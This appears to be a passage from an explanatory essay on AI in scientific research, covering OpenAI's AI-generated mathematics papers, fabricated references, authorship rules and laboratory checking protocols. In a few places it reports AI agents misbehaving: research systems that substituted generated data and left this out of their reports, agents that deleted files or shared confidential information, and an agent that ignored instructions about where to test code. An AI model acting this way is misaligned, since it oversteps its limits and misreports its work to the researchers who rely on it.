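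An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by 金融界 said the company welcomes scrutiny, corrects errors promptly and withdraws papers it cannot repair. The spokesperson described this as an iterative process, as with other research manuscripts. But a human author who posts a preprint usually asks colleagues to read one paper, whereas OpenAI was asking for hundreds of readers at once. An independent group of professional mathematicians objected that nobody in the field had requested the work. It called the release a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

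Mathematicians can now do some of the formalising themselves. Taylor has published instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own papers in Lean. A specialist interested in one of OpenAI's uncertified theorems could try formalising it with another model, then read the formal statement carefully. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large formalisation effort but warns against doing it as fast as possible. It argues that a badly done effort would waste resources at best and more likely do lasting damage.

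### Two proofs that people worked through

Other mathematicians have taken on the checking themselves. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that joins every point in a network with the smallest total length or cost, such as the least cable needed to connect every town in a region. Their algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, a combination researchers had sought for decades.

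The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the paper in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Khanna and his co-authors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. The users did the work that OpenAI had left to its readers in October. Simplifying is also a way of checking, because it is hard to shorten an argument without finding out what each part does. Their readers get an account from three people who understand the algorithm and can answer questions about it.

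The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, also from November, was checked both by a program and by people. The conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot manage with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) reports that a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of a run, using an Anthropic model that is not public. According to Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), the proof has a Lean certificate, and human experts have gone through it and understood it.

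Once Lean had accepted every step, the experts were unlikely to find a sign error, but they could confirm that the formal theorem was the conjecture people had been trying to prove. They could also learn why it is true, which may help with other problems. Lean's check and the experts' review fail in different ways, so together they are more useful than either alone. But experts can more easily give this much attention to one famous conjecture than to 722 manuscripts.

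### Credit and responsibility

Mathematicians and AI companies disagree about whose name belongs on this work. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration (June 2026, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026), which reserves credit for humans. The question affects much of the field, since by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some AI contribution.

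Each practice has a weakness. A company can correct and withdraw papers, as OpenAI did within a day, but a puzzled reader can't tell from a company name which person understands the argument. A model can often explain a proof but can't bear the consequences if the proof is wrong, so when Claude is listed as the author, someone at Anthropic still has to take responsibility. Crediting only humans, as most journals also require, gives readers a person to hold to account, but it fits awkwardly with the spanning-tree paper because no human had its main ideas. Khanna and his co-authors handled this sensibly by signing the paper, which made them answerable for it, and stating plainly where the ideas came from.

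Responsibility also extends beyond correctness. OpenAI had published ten earlier results in August 2026, each with a Lean certificate, and experts accused it of research misconduct. The company told *Scientific American* ("OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say," 2026) that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. The mathematician Fournier-Facio replied that OpenAI now fully took part in high-level research and should be held to the same academic standards as everyone else. Lean cannot check whether work meets some of those standards. As mvidmar points out in *The AI Architect*, it verified every step of the ten proofs but could not check whether someone else had already written the arguments.

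### Is a correct proof enough?

On 11 September 2026, a few weeks before the release, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object to companies treating famous problems as benchmarks, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

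Solving famous problems has traditionally been a good proxy for mathematical progress because people usually had to invent new ideas that they could then use elsewhere. A proof that nobody can follow still settles whether the theorem is true, which is useful to anyone who needs the theorem, but it may teach the field very little. On this view, a release of hundreds of barely readable papers could score very well and still be poor mathematics.

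In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), by contrast, Buzzard says he is extremely excited about the future of mathematics, though he acknowledges that many of his colleagues are upset. Experts understood the Aaronson-Ambainis proof within weeks, which supports some of his optimism. OpenAI also plans to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results by AI. But these efforts rely on the time of a limited number of specialists, and the medallists' complaint will become more pressing if models keep producing proofs faster than specialists can study them.

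### Why a biologist has no Lean

A program can check a mathematical theorem because someone can write down all the definitions and axioms it follows from. But the claim that a gene drives an autoimmune disease depends on facts about cells. Lean could confirm that a statistical formula follows from its assumptions, and a provenance check could confirm that a number came from the right file. Neither would show that the samples had stayed frozen or that an antibody bound only its intended target.

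Such a claim is also hard to state precisely enough for a checker to test. "The gene drives the disease" might mean that it causes most cases or a few, in one type of cell or several, alone or together with other genes. Mathematicians needed thousands of lines of definitions to state the classification of finite simple groups, but they agreed on the definitions. Biologists often work out what a claim means while testing it.

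Biologists can test their claims by running experiments, but experiments produce errors too. Suppose an agent proposes 4,000 hypotheses, about as many as the problems OpenAI gave its model, and one in ten is true. If the laboratory's tests detect 80 per cent of the true hypotheses and wrongly support 5 per cent of the false ones, the laboratory would get 320 correct positive results and 180 wrong ones. More than a third of its apparent discoveries would be false. These rates are invented, but any test that sometimes passes a false hypothesis has the same problem, and it gets worse as the share of true hypotheses falls.

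Programs can also check some results in laboratory science. They can score a predicted protein structure against a measured one, or test whether new code gives the same answers as old code. Developers can do much of the checking in these cases, as they can with proofs, but only because someone has already made the measurements or written the reference code. Nobody has made such measurements for the biologist's gene, so the laboratory would have to block the gene in living cells, compare them with untreated ones and repeat the experiment. That could take months and might still not settle the question.

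## Fabricated references and the rules that hold authors to account

A biologist can check whether a cited paper exists in about a minute by searching for its title and comparing the authors, whereas testing whether a gene drives a disease can take months. Yet fabricated references, which cite works that do not exist, now reach print often enough that one leading conference has rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted. arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, suspends authors for a year for including such references.

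### How a language model invents a reference

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *GhostCite* that when a language model writes references without looking them up, it predicts which words are likely to come next, as it does for any other text. In a paper on computer vision, the likely words include the surnames of prolific researchers, terms such as "transformer" and the name of a large conference. Each piece may be real even though no paper combines them. References also follow a rigid format, which makes them easy to imitate.

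Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, including GPT-5, for references in 40 areas of computer science and collected 375,440. The share of invalid references ranged from 14 per cent for the best model to 95 per cent for the worst. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

Some fabricated references had appeared in earlier papers. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, traced one to the first version of another preprint, whose authors later corrected it, and suspects that a model had learned it from there. Xu and colleagues found invalid references that recurred in as many as 16 papers, a pattern that people copying from each other's reference lists would also produce.

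AI tools can insert false references even when the user hasn't asked for any. Maxim Topaz, who develops AI for healthcare at Columbia University, was using an AI tool to polish his papers when it added a fabricated source to one of them, which the journal noticed. "I'm an AI researcher. I know about hallucinations," he told Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*. He then set out to count how often this happens.

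### What the counts measure

Topaz and his colleagues used software to check papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. According to HealthDay (2026), they looked only at references with a PubMed identifier, the number assigned to each paper listed in PubMed, and classed a reference as fabricated if they could not find it in any database. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, instead estimated fabrication statistically. Some real references fail to match any database entry, for example because they contain typing errors, so the team measured how often this happened before ChatGPT's release and treated any later excess over that rate as fabrication. This method cannot identify which references are false, but it can cover millions of papers.

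Other counts come from computer science conferences. GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, scanned most of the papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, and its staff reviewed what the software flagged. For *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) ran their own software on papers from four conferences, including NeurIPS. The organisers of ACL 2026, a leading conference on language processing, checked accepted papers just before publication, and experts confirmed every flagged reference.

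| Count | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz's team | 2,471,758 biomedical papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million papers in four archives, 2020 to 2025 | An estimated 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 |
| GPTZero | 4,841 of 5,290 accepted papers at NeurIPS 2025 | 100 fabricated references in 53 papers (1.1%) |
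| Russinovich and colleagues | Accepted papers at four conferences | In 2025, about 5% of papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two |
| ACL 2026 | Accepted papers (the organisers' statement gives no total) | More than 100 papers with at least one |

The two NeurIPS figures differ widely, perhaps partly because Russinovich and colleagues used software to decide which references were "likely" false, whereas people at GPTZero confirmed each one. Finding out which figure is more accurate would require comparing the two lists reference by reference.

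The biomedical figures differ even more. In late 2025, Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or roughly 0.013 per cent of the references it checked. Zhao and colleagues put the rate in the same archive at 0.27 per cent in August 2025, about 20 times higher. Much of the difference probably arises because an invented paper has no PubMed identifier of its own, so Topaz's team could catch a fabricated reference only if it carried a false one. Practical Neurology adds that the team estimated how many of the references it flagged were actually fabricated, but not how many fabrications it missed. The team's total is therefore best read as a minimum.

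The studies all show that fabricated references are becoming more common. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives Topaz's rates as one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, about a tenfold rise. The "twelvefold" figure in many reports refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, reports separately. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with fabricated references at the three main language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers were from a single conference in late 2025.

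None of these counts proves that AI wrote a particular reference. Topaz's team also lists deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, as possible causes. But Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing. Most of the affected papers had only a few, and 92 per cent of the 53 NeurIPS papers had one or two. This looks more like carelessness than fraud, though Topaz's team found one paper in which 18 of the 30 references were false.

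### Which checks catch them

Ansari sorted the 100 NeurIPS references by their most obvious fault. The last column of the table gives the simplest check that would catch each kind of fault.

| Fault | Share | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66% | An invented title, authors and journal details | Search for the title |
| Corrupted details | 27% | A real paper with the wrong authors or year | Compare every detail with the publisher's record |
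| Hijacked identifier | 4% | A working link to an unrelated paper | Open the link and read the title |
| Placeholder | 2% | An author named "Firstname Lastname" | Read the reference list |
| Plausible title | 1% | A title that would suit a real researcher, who never wrote it | Search for the title |

Ansari worked alone to classify the references, and the categories in the first and last rows are hard to tell apart. Every reference also had a second fault, which in 29 cases was a hijacked identifier. About a third of the references therefore led to a real but different paper, so a program that tested only whether links work would have passed them.

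Software can do most of the searching. Russinovich and colleagues put the price at about four cents per paper, so checking all 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025 would have cost less than $900. But software also flags real works that databases lack or list differently. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as fabricated. Xu and colleagues confirmed 739 of 2,530, which took 16 people about a month.

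An author can check a paper's references more easily than anyone else. They have perhaps 50 references and ought to have a copy of each cited paper already. An organiser has to be sure that a reference is false before rejecting someone's work, while an author who can't find a source can remove it.

### What a developer can prevent

Developers can stop most fabricated references before a user sees them. Their tools can search a database of real papers, let the language model choose among the results, and have ordinary software copy the title, authors and year into the reference list. Google's Science One already takes its references from a database.

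*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes invented papers from real ones with corrupted details. A model that finds a real paper can still get the details wrong if it types out the reference itself. Zhao and colleagues note that fabricated references began to rise fastest in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT came out, and suggest that the arrival of AI search and research assistants may be the reason. If they are right, giving a model a search tool does not guarantee that its references are real.

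A tool for polishing text needs a different safeguard. Polishing doesn't require changing the reference list, so the developer could lock the list or highlight every change. Either measure would probably have spared Topaz embarrassment.

Databases have weaker coverage of old books, reports and works in languages other than English, so a tool that can't find a record for one of these should leave the reference blank. Even when a record is real, the paper may not support the sentence citing it. Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with fabricated references, even the valid references favoured scientists who were already prominent, and retrieval would not necessarily remove that bias.

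### Why people skip a one-minute check

Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers. Among those who used AI, 87 per cent said they always verified the references it gave them. Yet 41.5 per cent of all respondents copied reference entries in BibTeX, a common file format, without checking them. Both answers can be true, because many people copy these entries from a publisher's website, where they are usually right. Of the 30 respondents who reviewed papers, 77 per cent did not check references thoroughly and 80 per cent had never suspected a fake one. The sample is small, and people who answer a survey about citations may be more careful than most.

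Reviewers volunteer their time and have a method and results to assess, so it is understandable if they assume that the author has read the sources. But the author may expect them to catch mistakes. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and estimate that 85 per cent of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. They also estimate that 79 per cent of fabricated references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, whose job does not include auditing reference lists.

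### Why the author answers for the tool

arXiv's code of conduct, which FlowingData (2026) quotes, makes each author fully responsible for everything in a paper, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". Most publishers also forbid authors to list an AI system as a co-author. The two rules belong together, because if a tool could be an author, the people could blame it for its share of the mistakes.

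Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, defend both rules. They argue that someone is morally responsible for an act only if they caused it, had a duty concerning it, and are a moral agent, a being that understands its obligations and can act because of them. If a three-year-old breaks a plate in a shop, the child caused the damage but is not to blame, though the parent may be for failing to supervise. Similarly, a research agent can cause an error in a paper, but the blame falls on the scientist who should have been supervising it. Authors must also consent to publication, and Resnik and colleagues say that only a moral agent can give valid consent.

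They acknowledge that philosophers disagree about what moral agency requires. They list a body, consciousness and emotions such as guilt among the properties AI lacks, but some philosophers require less. The rule can be justified without settling this, because it also has a practical basis. A journal can write to an author years later, ask for the data and, if necessary, notify their employer, but it can't do that with a version of a model that the developer has withdrawn.

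That practical argument does not exclude companies, which can answer letters and lose money. Resnik and colleagues discuss companies mainly as a legal comparison. US law has given corporations rights for more than a century but still does not recognise them as inventors. A company that signs a paper, as OpenAI does in mathematics, partly meets the need for someone to answer for the work.

A harder objection is that when an agent did nearly everything, the paper has no eligible author, because people who only read the draft haven't earned authorship. Resnik and colleagues reply that people should take a substantial part from the start. If they didn't, they may still be able to add something of value by auditing the data or reproducing the experiment. People could abuse this option by making a token contribution to get credit, but the paper needs a real audit anyway.

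Resnik and colleagues give human authors three duties:

- **Oversight.** Authors should stay involved throughout and treat the agent as they would a graduate student, expecting mistakes and giving critical feedback. Some will object that this defeats the purpose of an autonomous tool. Resnik and colleagues answer that efficiency should not come at the expense of rigour, and that agents have deleted files and shared confidential information.
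- **Disclosure.** Authors should report substantial uses of AI, including the system's name and version and what exactly it did. Readers need this to judge and repeat the work.
- **Accountability.** After publication, authors should answer questions, share data and code, correct or retract the paper if necessary, and respond to accusations of misconduct.

The last duty has legal weight in the United States, where federal rules allow a finding of research misconduct against someone who acted recklessly, even without intending to deceive. Resnik and colleagues consider it reckless to use AI for research without reviewing its output. They concede that such a case would be unprecedented and that institutions need guidance on how to distinguish recklessness from negligence.

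### What happens to authors who are caught

arXiv's threshold for a penalty is "incontrovertible evidence" that authors did not check what a language model wrote. Besides fabricated references, CERN Courier (2026) mentions comments that the model left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. Conferences have set rules of their own. EMNLP, another language-processing conference, has arranged for GPTZero to check every reference in every submission.

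| Body | What triggers the penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Incontrovertible evidence of unchecked AI output | One-year suspension, after which some authors must first submit peer-reviewed work, typically three times |
| ACL 2026 | A reference that experts confirm does not exist | Rejection, even after acceptance; authors may resubmit in the normal way |
| EMNLP 2026 | A reference that nobody can verify | Possible rejection, and possible exclusion of all the authors from the 2026 and 2027 conferences |

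The EMNLP entry comes from GPTZero, which has an interest in making the rule sound strict. The company's wording is broader than ACL's rule, because it could cover a real thesis that is too obscure to verify. ICLR, a large AI conference, has also hired GPTZero, according to Fortune (2026).

arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. This may seem harsh on a statistician who never saw the reference list, but it gives every co-author a reason to ask who checked it. Zhao and colleagues found lower rates of fabrication in larger teams, which fits the idea that more people catch more errors, though large teams differ from small ones in other ways. For physics collaborations with thousands of members, arXiv leaves the main penalty to the collaboration.

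These penalties will probably fall most heavily on people early in their careers. Last authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62 per cent fewer previous papers than last authors on comparable ones. A one-year suspension harms a doctoral student looking for a first job far more than it harms a professor. This is a reason for supervisors to teach students to check references, and for arXiv to keep its high threshold.

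Journals have been slower to act. When Topaz's team did its audit, publishers had retracted only 1.6 per cent of the papers with fabricated references. Retraction would be excessive for many of the rest, since one false reference among fifty may not affect the findings, but journals should at least publish a correction. The team wants journals to check references automatically on submission and to screen papers they have already published.

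Integrity experts interviewed for Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) approved of arXiv's policy but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that detection tools soon go out of date as AI improves and users adapt. The counts of fabricated references mostly predate the penalties, so they can't show whether the penalties work.

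### A record of decisions

An author can follow all these rules by writing, "We used an AI research agent for literature search and data analysis and reviewed its output." A reader learns that AI was involved, but not whether it affected the result. The UC OSPO Network describes a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The researchers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested, or which suggestions they had accepted, rejected or revised.

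Trattner, writing in *PLOS Biology* in December 2026, proposes that researchers keep a short record, as they work, of the choices that AI shaped, including what to study. The timing matters because people who explain a decision a year later tend to remember better reasons than they had at the time.

A separate proposal, *Disclosure is not documentation*, lists fields for a record of AI use, including the task, tool, type of input, prompt, what happened to the output, and how people verified it. The invented entry below, set in the biologist's laboratory, uses these fields and adds the decision, which is Trattner's concern.

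| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Choose one gene to block in living cells |
| Tool | Research agent, version of 3 November |
| Input | Gene activity in immune cells from 24 patients, without names |
| Prompt | Rank the genes most likely to drive the disease |
| AI's suggestion | Discard cells with more than 5% mitochondrial RNA, a sign of damage, and test gene A |
| Verification | A doctoral student repeated the ranking with our usual limit of 10%; gene B came first and gene A fourth |
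| Decision | Test gene A |
| Reason | We already have a good antibody for gene A |

The one-sentence disclosure would be true of this study, but it would omit that gene A ranked first only under the agent's definition of a damaged cell, and that the laboratory chose gene A partly for convenience. Gene A may still be the right one. A reviewer who reads the record can ask for a test of gene B, and another laboratory can start with gene B if gene A fails.

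*Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* warns that an ordinary writing project can involve hundreds of prompts, and that collecting them all may take so many hours that otherwise honest researchers decide not to mention using AI. A record of decisions avoids most of this work because the laboratory writes an entry only when a suggestion could change the result.

Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, raises the problem that honest authors have to explain themselves, while dishonest ones can leave the box blank. A shorter form does not solve this. He cites the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology*, which does not require AI disclosures, although AI used to conduct research still belongs in a paper's methods. A decision record would be just as easy to falsify. It would mainly help honest teams, who could retrace their steps when a result fails.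 It could also protect them in a misconduct inquiry, because a dated entry showing that someone checked the output is good evidence against recklessness.

### What binds the developer

None of these sanctions applies to the company whose tool fabricated the reference. Contracts tend to make the user responsible for checking. Google's notice makes Co-Scientist's users responsible for their decisions. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individuals outside Europe required users to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, and capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or the past year's fees. A laboratory that lost a year's work to a faulty analysis would recover very little under such a cap.

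The European Commission's guidelines on generative AI in research are not binding. The 2025 version holds researchers accountable for content they produce with AI and also advises research organisations and funders. It has no separate recommendations for developers. RAISE does ask developers to disclose how their tools perform, but compliance is voluntary.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but much of it does not apply to these tools. It exempts systems and models that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research and development, so a tool made specially for scientists may not be subject to duties that cover general products. A general chatbot is not exempt, but the Act does not class helping to write a paper as a high-risk use. The strict duties on providers and deployers of high-risk systems, including human oversight, therefore do not normally apply. Companies that supply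 general-purpose models must document the models' capabilities and limitations for businesses that build products on them, but the Act does not require those businesses to pass the information on to scientists who use the products.

### Faults that the author cannot see

Suppose an agent replaces part of the biologist's data with data it generated and leaves this out of its report, much as two research systems did in Luo and colleagues' experiments. The biologist checks every reference, finds nothing wrong and publishes. Under arXiv's code, the biologist is as responsible for the false data as for a false reference. It seems unfair to blame the biologist for a fault that the tool concealed.

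The usual reply is that only the author can decide to publish. The developer doesn't know which outputs will end up in a paper, and an author who can't inspect the data can refuse to put their name to the result. This is a good argument for making the author correct the paper, because somebody has to and readers can find the author, but it is a weaker argument for punishing them. The parent in the shop is to blame because they could have watched the child. An author could have looked up a reference, but may have been unable to discover a substitution if the tool kept no record of it. Such an author is at fault mainly for relying on a tool that can't be inspected, which is more serious if better tools were available.

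Resnik and colleagues argue that the scientist should be held responsible because otherwise nobody would be. That overlooks the developer. By their own test, the people who designed the tool are also candidates for responsibility, because they helped to cause the error and are moral agents. But they have no clear duty, since the terms of use disclaim it and the law mostly doesn't impose one. A large institution can create such a duty with a contract that requires the developer to provide complete traces and report known faults, but a doctoral student who accepts the standard terms cannot.

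## How laboratories organise the checking

A small laboratory usually has to accept a developer's standard terms, so it needs its own routines for catching faults. Many researchers are working out these routines while still learning the tools. In a global survey cited by Aiken et al. (2026), 58 per cent of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37 per cent in 2024, but only 27 per cent thought they had adequate training. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) describes a separate survey by the publisher Wiley, in which use rose from 45 to 62 per cent over the same period and the share of researchers who worried about hallucinations rose from 51 to 64 per cent.

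### What scientists want to check

Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle that builds its own research tools, interviewed 17 scientists from the natural, applied and social sciences. It asked where they would welcome an agent's help, what could go wrong, and which safeguards they would need. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026) draws five dimensions of trust from the scientists' answers. The table applies each dimension to the biologist with the immune-cell data.

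| Dimension | What the biologist would ask |
|---|---|
| Validation | Does the result hold up against the original papers and a second analysis? |
| Privacy | Who can see the patients' data, and where does the agent send it? |
| Objectivity | Did the agent look for evidence against the gene the laboratory favours? |
| Accountability | Who checks the finding and stands behind it? |
| Transparency | Which methods did the agent use, which files did it open, and which sources did it leave out? |

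A tool's accuracy score covers only the first of these questions. If the agent names the right gene after opening patient files it had no permission to read, the biologist still has a serious problem.

Several interviewees said they checked AI answers against the original publications. They worried about subtle mistakes in confidently worded answers, and about tools that retrieve only studies that support a favoured hypothesis. Some were excited by the prospect of faster progress, while others were anxious about what would be left for human scientists to do.

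Ai2 proposes a "participatory benchmark", for which scientists would help define the practices and safety rules that agents must follow. One test might measure whether an agent overlooks contradictory evidence when it reviews the literature. Another might record whether an agent that writes code opens files outside its permitted folders. The second would be much easier to build because a computer can log every file an agent opens. For the first, experts would have to agree on which contradictory papers a good review should include. The researchers who scored proposals for *TASTE* often disagreed until they had discussed them, so reaching agreement could take a lot of expert time.

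Ai2 found its interviewees through a network from its earlier surveys, so they were probably more willing than most scientists to talk to an AI developer. With 17 interviews, Ai2 could identify kinds of concern but not measure how common each one is.

### What researchers do with a tool in front of them

People don't always check as carefully as they say they do. For *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) therefore asked 15 researchers to think aloud while they worked. The participants used Research Rabbit, which finds papers through citation networks, and Elicit, which summarises papers and answers questions about them. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, they started from a paper close to their own field, picked out a few lines of research, explored one of them and judged the AI's summaries.

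Nine of the 15 participants complained that they couldn't tell where the tools got their information or why they had selected certain papers. Seven said the tools sounded confident whether or not a clear answer existed. Eight checked names, years and citations by hand, sometimes repeatedly, and ten kept AI to low-stakes jobs such as organising papers. Participants did find relevant papers faster. However, Gautam and Choi conclude that the extra checking often adds to researchers' mental burden, though they didn't measure that burden or the gain in speed.

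Participants also relied on shortcuts, such as trusting a paper because they recognised its author. This may work for a list of real papers, but it is a poor defence against fabricated references, which often carry the names of prolific researchers. Recognising an author also doesn't establish that a paper is relevant. One participant, a doctoral student in neuroscience, described real citations that had no connection to the point they were supposed to support.

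According to UT iSchool's *What Are Best Practices for AI Use in Early-Stage Scientific Research?*, Gautam found that researchers grew more suspicious as a tool sounded more confident, whereas some physicians in the trials of automation bias followed wrong advice. One possible reason for the difference is that people are more likely to voice doubts when they have to explain their thinking to an observer. Gautam says that thinking aloud distorts behaviour less than a survey does, but the paper includes the caveat that putting a judgement into words may change it. Because nobody planted errors in the tools' answers, the study can't show whether the participants' wariness helped them catch mistakes.

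Most participants were doctoral students, and many had started their research before AI tools became widespread. Both tools have also changed since the sessions.

### Reviewing the plan before the work starts

An agent can make checking easier by showing its planned steps. European XFEL, a research centre near Hamburg, produces intense X-ray pulses that visiting scientists use to study matter. Some of their experiments generate petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data, which may take months to analyse. Fuchs, Gelisio and colleagues built an agent that finds the relevant documentation and writes the analysis code (*From Overload to Insights*, 2026). Before it acts, the agent shows a checklist of steps that the user can change.

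In the biologist's project, such a list might include "discard cells with more than 5% mitochondrial RNA". The biologist could question that choice in seconds when reading the plan, but might need hours to find it in the finished code.

At first the XFEL agent asked for permission too often, even to read harmless files. Fuchs and colleagues concluded that it should ask only before sensitive actions, such as editing or running code, so that users would pay attention to the requests that mattered. A laboratory with patient data needs a different rule for reading files, because opening the wrong one can itself be a breach. Blocking the agent's access to patient files would be safer than relying on users to refuse permission.

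The agent also didn't reliably follow written instructions. Fuchs and colleagues told it in capital letters not to test code in its own sandbox, which had no access to the centre's data. They found its behaviour still varied with the language model, its settings and the wording of the instructions. They recommend enforcing rules with hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at set points. Their software didn't support hooks at the time, so they haven't shown how well this works.

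Thirteen staff members tried the agent on their own tasks in one-hour sessions. They liked being able to inspect the plan and follow links to sources. None was a visiting scientist, though, and two were managers who co-wrote the paper. The team kept changing the agent during and between sessions, and had no comparison group working without a plan. The study is therefore good evidence that people find a plan useful, but little evidence of how many mistakes a plan prevents. Staff also warned that an agent could create more work for them if visitors started asking for help with faulty AI code.

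### Deciding how hard to check

Toni Giorgino, a computational biophysicist, starts from the observation that AI has made code and prose much cheaper to produce without making them similarly cheaper to evaluate. Giorgino (2026), in *AI and the PI*, offers five principles for principal investigators, the scientists who run laboratories:

- **State the objective.** Decide whether a task is mainly meant to produce a result or to teach somebody. An urgent result from a familiar method can involve a lot of automation, while a learning task needs more direct work.
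- **Match the use of AI to the risk.** Automate most where errors are easy to find, as in formatting. Involve people more where errors are hard to detect or could change a scientific conclusion.
- **Value the path as well as the result.** Report the main assumptions, the approaches that were tried and rejected, the remaining uncertainty and any substantial contribution from AI.
- **Keep human owners.** Someone in the laboratory must be able to explain, test, modify and justify every piece of work that matters.
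- **Assess confidence independently.** Base it on controls and checks, and ignore how certain the model sounds.

The fourth principle is meant to guard against what Giorgino calls "knowledge debt", meaning code or results that nobody in the laboratory fully understands. The debt may go unnoticed until a trainee leaves or a reviewer asks for another analysis, and someone then has to spend the time the AI seemed to save. Giorgino bases the principles on his own experience and calls them provisional.

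Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, turn the second principle into a procedure for the life sciences. They ask whether anyone can check the output independently, whether the researcher would recognise an error, and what would happen if the output were wrong. The answers lead to one of three levels of checking:

| Situation | Level of checking | Example |
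|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, within the researcher's expertise | Spot checks | A draft agenda for a group meeting |
| High stakes or intended for publication | Systematic verification | A ranking of genes for the next experiment |
| Outside the researcher's expertise | Validation by someone qualified, however reasonable the output looks | An unfamiliar statistical model |

Some warning signs call for an immediate check at any level. They include a result that fits the hypothesis perfectly, an unfamiliar reference in the researcher's own field and a precise statistic with no source.

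The framework depends on researchers knowing the limits of their expertise, and someone new to a method may not know enough to recognise those limits. A laboratory could reduce this problem by having a second person assign the level. Sharpton and colleagues tested 24 accompanying prompts on six language models, but they describe this as an internal check. They haven't tested whether laboratories that use the framework catch more errors.

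Some consider writing code one of the safer uses of AI because people can test the result. Auslander (2026) is stricter. In *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs*, she wants researchers to verify every line, and to use generated code only if they could have worked out the underlying solution themselves. Nobody could check the 42,000 lines of an average Kosmos run this way in a reasonable time, but a laboratory could check the few hundred lines that its main conclusion depends on and test the rest.

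Auslander also says that researchers should choose their statistical test before they begin the analysis, because AI makes it easy to keep trying different tests until one gives a significant result.

### A protocol for one small laboratory

Suppose the biologist runs a group with a data analyst and a doctoral student. They have measured gene activity in 120,000 immune cells, about 5,000 from each of 24 patients. Twelve patients were having a flare-up of the disease and twelve were in remission. The group wants an agent to find genes whose activity differs between flare-up and remission, and to recommend one to block in living cells. The group could combine the ideas above into the following protocol, in which all the numbers are illustrative.

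| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who approves the tool? | The biologist, after the analyst has assessed it and the hospital has authorised the use of patient data |
| What must it pass? | Three known-answer tests, repeated whenever the model or its settings change |
| Which steps need sign-off? | Matching samples to patients, discarding cells, choosing the statistical test, and starting an experiment |
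| What does someone recompute? | The result for the recommended gene and for five others chosen at random |
| What goes in the log? | The trace, the model version, the approved plan, sign-offs, rejected approaches, decisions and checking time |
| Who can stop the work? | Anyone in the group |

#### Approving and testing the tool

The analyst can use RAISE's handover framework to assess the tool. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* says that institutions may need new roles, such as AI-validation specialists. A three-person group can't afford a specialist, but a university could share one among many laboratories.

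Auslander advises against putting raw sequences or clinical data into an outside AI service without explicit authorisation. Sharing unpublished results and ideas also requires permission from the collaborators concerned. The group may therefore have to run the agent on the hospital's own computers.

For the first known-answer test, the group gives the agent an old, unpublished dataset that the analyst has already analysed by hand.

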